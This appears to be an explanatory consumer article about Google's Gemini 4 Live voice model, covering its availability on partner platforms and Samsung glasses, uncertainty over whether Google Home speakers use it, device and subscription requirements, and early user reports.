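Many people may talk to the model without knowing its name, because LiveKit, Agora and another platform company, Stream, can connect it to existing phone lines, websites and video calls. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to all of the model's speech. Callers can't hear it, but software can later use it to identify a recording as AI-generated.

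### What will the glasses do on 10 December?

McNeal lists Samsung's glasses, which Google calls "intelligent eyewear", among the places where people can find Gemini 4 Live. The glasses are available to pre-order but don't go on sale until 10 December.

The wearer will be able to ask about anything in the camera's view. In one of Google's examples, someone looks at an event poster and asks whether the event clashes with anything in their calendar. In another, the wearer adds an item to a grocery list. Google describes this help as "on-demand", so the wearer has to ask first. Google hasn't announced proactive video for glasses, though they would suit it well because the camera faces the same way as the wearer.

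The glasses will also have Gemini 4 Live Translate, the companion model that translates speech. A tourist at a market in Seoul could ask Gemini 4 Live about an unfamiliar vegetable, then use Live Translate to understand what the seller says about it.

Kowalski (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out* that the glasses work only with US and South Korean accounts. Google's launch post mentions those two countries only as the first to get translation on the glasses. Because Kowalski's description covers the glasses as a whole, anyone with an account from another country should check before ordering.

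### Is Google Home getting Gemini 4 Live?

Google is giving its speakers and displays a faster Gemini Live, but no available source confirms that it uses Gemini 4 Live. The uncertainty comes from Google Home's release notes of 25 November, a week before Gemini 4 Live came out, in which Google promised "the improved Gemini Live that we recently announced" over the coming weeks. *Google Home and Gemini Get 19+ Changes in Fresh Update* (Kellen, 2026) reprints the notes.

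That announcement was on 17 November. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) links the improved Gemini Live to the previous week's news about Nest thermostats and Google Home cameras. *Google Home Rolls Out Huge Fall 2026 Update* (Kellen, 2026) describes the same news, which mostly recapped earlier changes but also included improvements to Gemini Live.

Google promises "faster Gemini performance" in the summary of its post from that day, *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026). Neither the release notes nor Keverenge's report includes a model name.

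The timing gives some reason to suspect that Gemini 4 Live powers the Home upgrade. Google announced the upgrade 15 days before it launched the model, and the two rollouts overlap. Google also describes both as faster and more natural, though that description could fit almost any new voice model.

Google's launch post suggests that Google Home doesn't have these features. The post lists the Gemini app, Search Live, the glasses and several tools for developers, but not Google Home, which would be a large product to leave out by accident. TrustList's summary of the model card doesn't include it either.

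Google has also named the model behind a Home upgrade before. In May, it announced in its release notes that Gemini for Home, the voice assistant on its speakers and displays, was moving to Gemini 3.1. If the November upgrade used an unreleased model, Google would have had a reason to leave the name out of the notes, but it still didn't add Google Home to the list on 2 December, when it could have.

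The simplest guess is that the upgrade started on Gemini 3.8 Live, the current live model in November. Google could also change the model partway through the rollout, since it runs on Google's servers, not the speaker. Google hasn't named the model, so the 0.39-second start time and other test results for Gemini 4 Live may not apply to Home users.

### What changes for someone with a Google speaker?

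Users start a conversation by saying "Hey Google, let's chat". With the improved Gemini Live, they can set timers, add reminders and control home devices without ending the conversation.

Google says in the notes that Gemini Live now supports "all your daily actions", but its only examples are timers and lights. Keverenge also mentions reminders. Someone asking Gemini Live what could replace the cream in a sauce, for example, can have it set a 12-minute timer and turn off the hall lights, then continue the conversation about the sauce. Users with more complicated routines will have to test whether Gemini Live can handle them.

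Not every speaker can run Gemini Live. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* divides the devices as follows:

- *With Gemini Live:* Google Home Speaker (2026), Nest Audio, Nest Mini (2nd generation), Google Home Mini (1st generation), Nest Hub (1st and 2nd generation) and Nest Hub Max.
- *Without Gemini Live:* the original Google Home, Google Home Max, Nest Wifi point and speakers from other companies.

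The Home Mini qualifies, but the much larger Home Max doesn't. Google's own speakers also need Cast firmware 3.76 or later, and its displays need Fuchsia firmware 28 or later.

The user also has to be in Early Access, Google's programme for using Gemini for Home before its general release, and someone in the home has to pay for Google Home Premium. *Gemini Live is Google Home's next upgrade project* (Diaz, 2026) reported in November that only subscribers would get the upgrade. Google is rolling it out over several weeks, so even a subscriber with the right speaker may have to wait.

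According to Google, users can set timers and reminders and control lights for free with ordinary commands. In the cooking example, a user without a subscription can still say "Hey Google, set a timer for 12 minutes". A subscription adds the open-ended conversation about the sauce, and now also lets the user set the timer during that conversation.

People who switch from Google Assistant can't go back. The change applies to everyone in the home and to every compatible device, including any added later. People can put off switching only until August 2027, when Google will retire Assistant from smart home devices, according to Keverenge.

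### Are ordinary commands faster too?

Google has separately sped up common smart home commands, such as turning on the lights or adjusting the thermostat, and users don't need to start a conversation to benefit. It finished rolling out these improvements by 25 November, and everyone in Early Access has them. The notes don't mention a subscription, and smart home control is among the free features.

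Google expects both the spoken response and the action to come sooner. For a command like "turn off the lights", the action matters more, and time to first audio doesn't measure it. A speaker could say "OK" after 0.39 seconds but take another two seconds to turn off the lights. Google hasn't published times for either the response or the action, so the notes don't show how much faster the lights will respond.

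The same update fixed two common annoyances. Gemini sometimes lost track of what a follow-up referred to, so if someone turned off the living room lights and then said "turn them back on", it might not know which lights they meant. It also sometimes answered "nothing is playing" when asked to stop music that was playing. For many people, these fixes may save more time than faster replies would, because users have to repeat a command that fails.

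Supported Google Home smart displays now have a "Sources" button that links to the web pages Gemini used for an answer. The button is easy to mistake for a feature of Gemini 4 Live, but it only links to existing pages, whereas Search Live creates visual responses to the question.

Nest cameras and doorbells can also now include off-camera sounds, such as a barking dog or breaking glass, in their descriptions of events. This requires the more expensive Premium Advanced plan. The descriptions are written rather than spoken, so they aren't proactive video.

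### What do early users think?

The most favourable independent reports are about Google Home, and they cover the period before most people could have had the improved Gemini Live. Tim (2026), in *Gemini for Home Update*, wrote on 11 November that the assistant had become a lot better since its launch, and especially liked the speed improvements in that day's update. Two weeks later, Keverenge reported that some users were starting to like it, particularly after its response times improved. Both reports probably reflect ordinary commands, and neither is evidence about Gemini 4 Live.

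Most early accounts of the new model come from companies that Google quotes in its launch post. Cheick Diakite, the founder of Soulnests, which is building a voice companion, found that the model could follow a speaker who switched languages and could understand a whisper. Jesse Hall of LiveKit likes being able to use one model for both simple and difficult calls. Vinu Somayaji, Aira's chief technology officer, says the model "gets that timing right" in proactive video.

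These people have used the model for real work, and the comment about whispering is about something the usual tests don't measure. But Google chose the quotes, and the companies sell or are building products that use its models. None of the quotes includes a number, such as how often the model misheard a whisper or spoke at the wrong time. Artificial Analysis' blind test calls, where Gemini 4 Live did worse than plain Gemini 3.8 Live, are better evidence of what people like.
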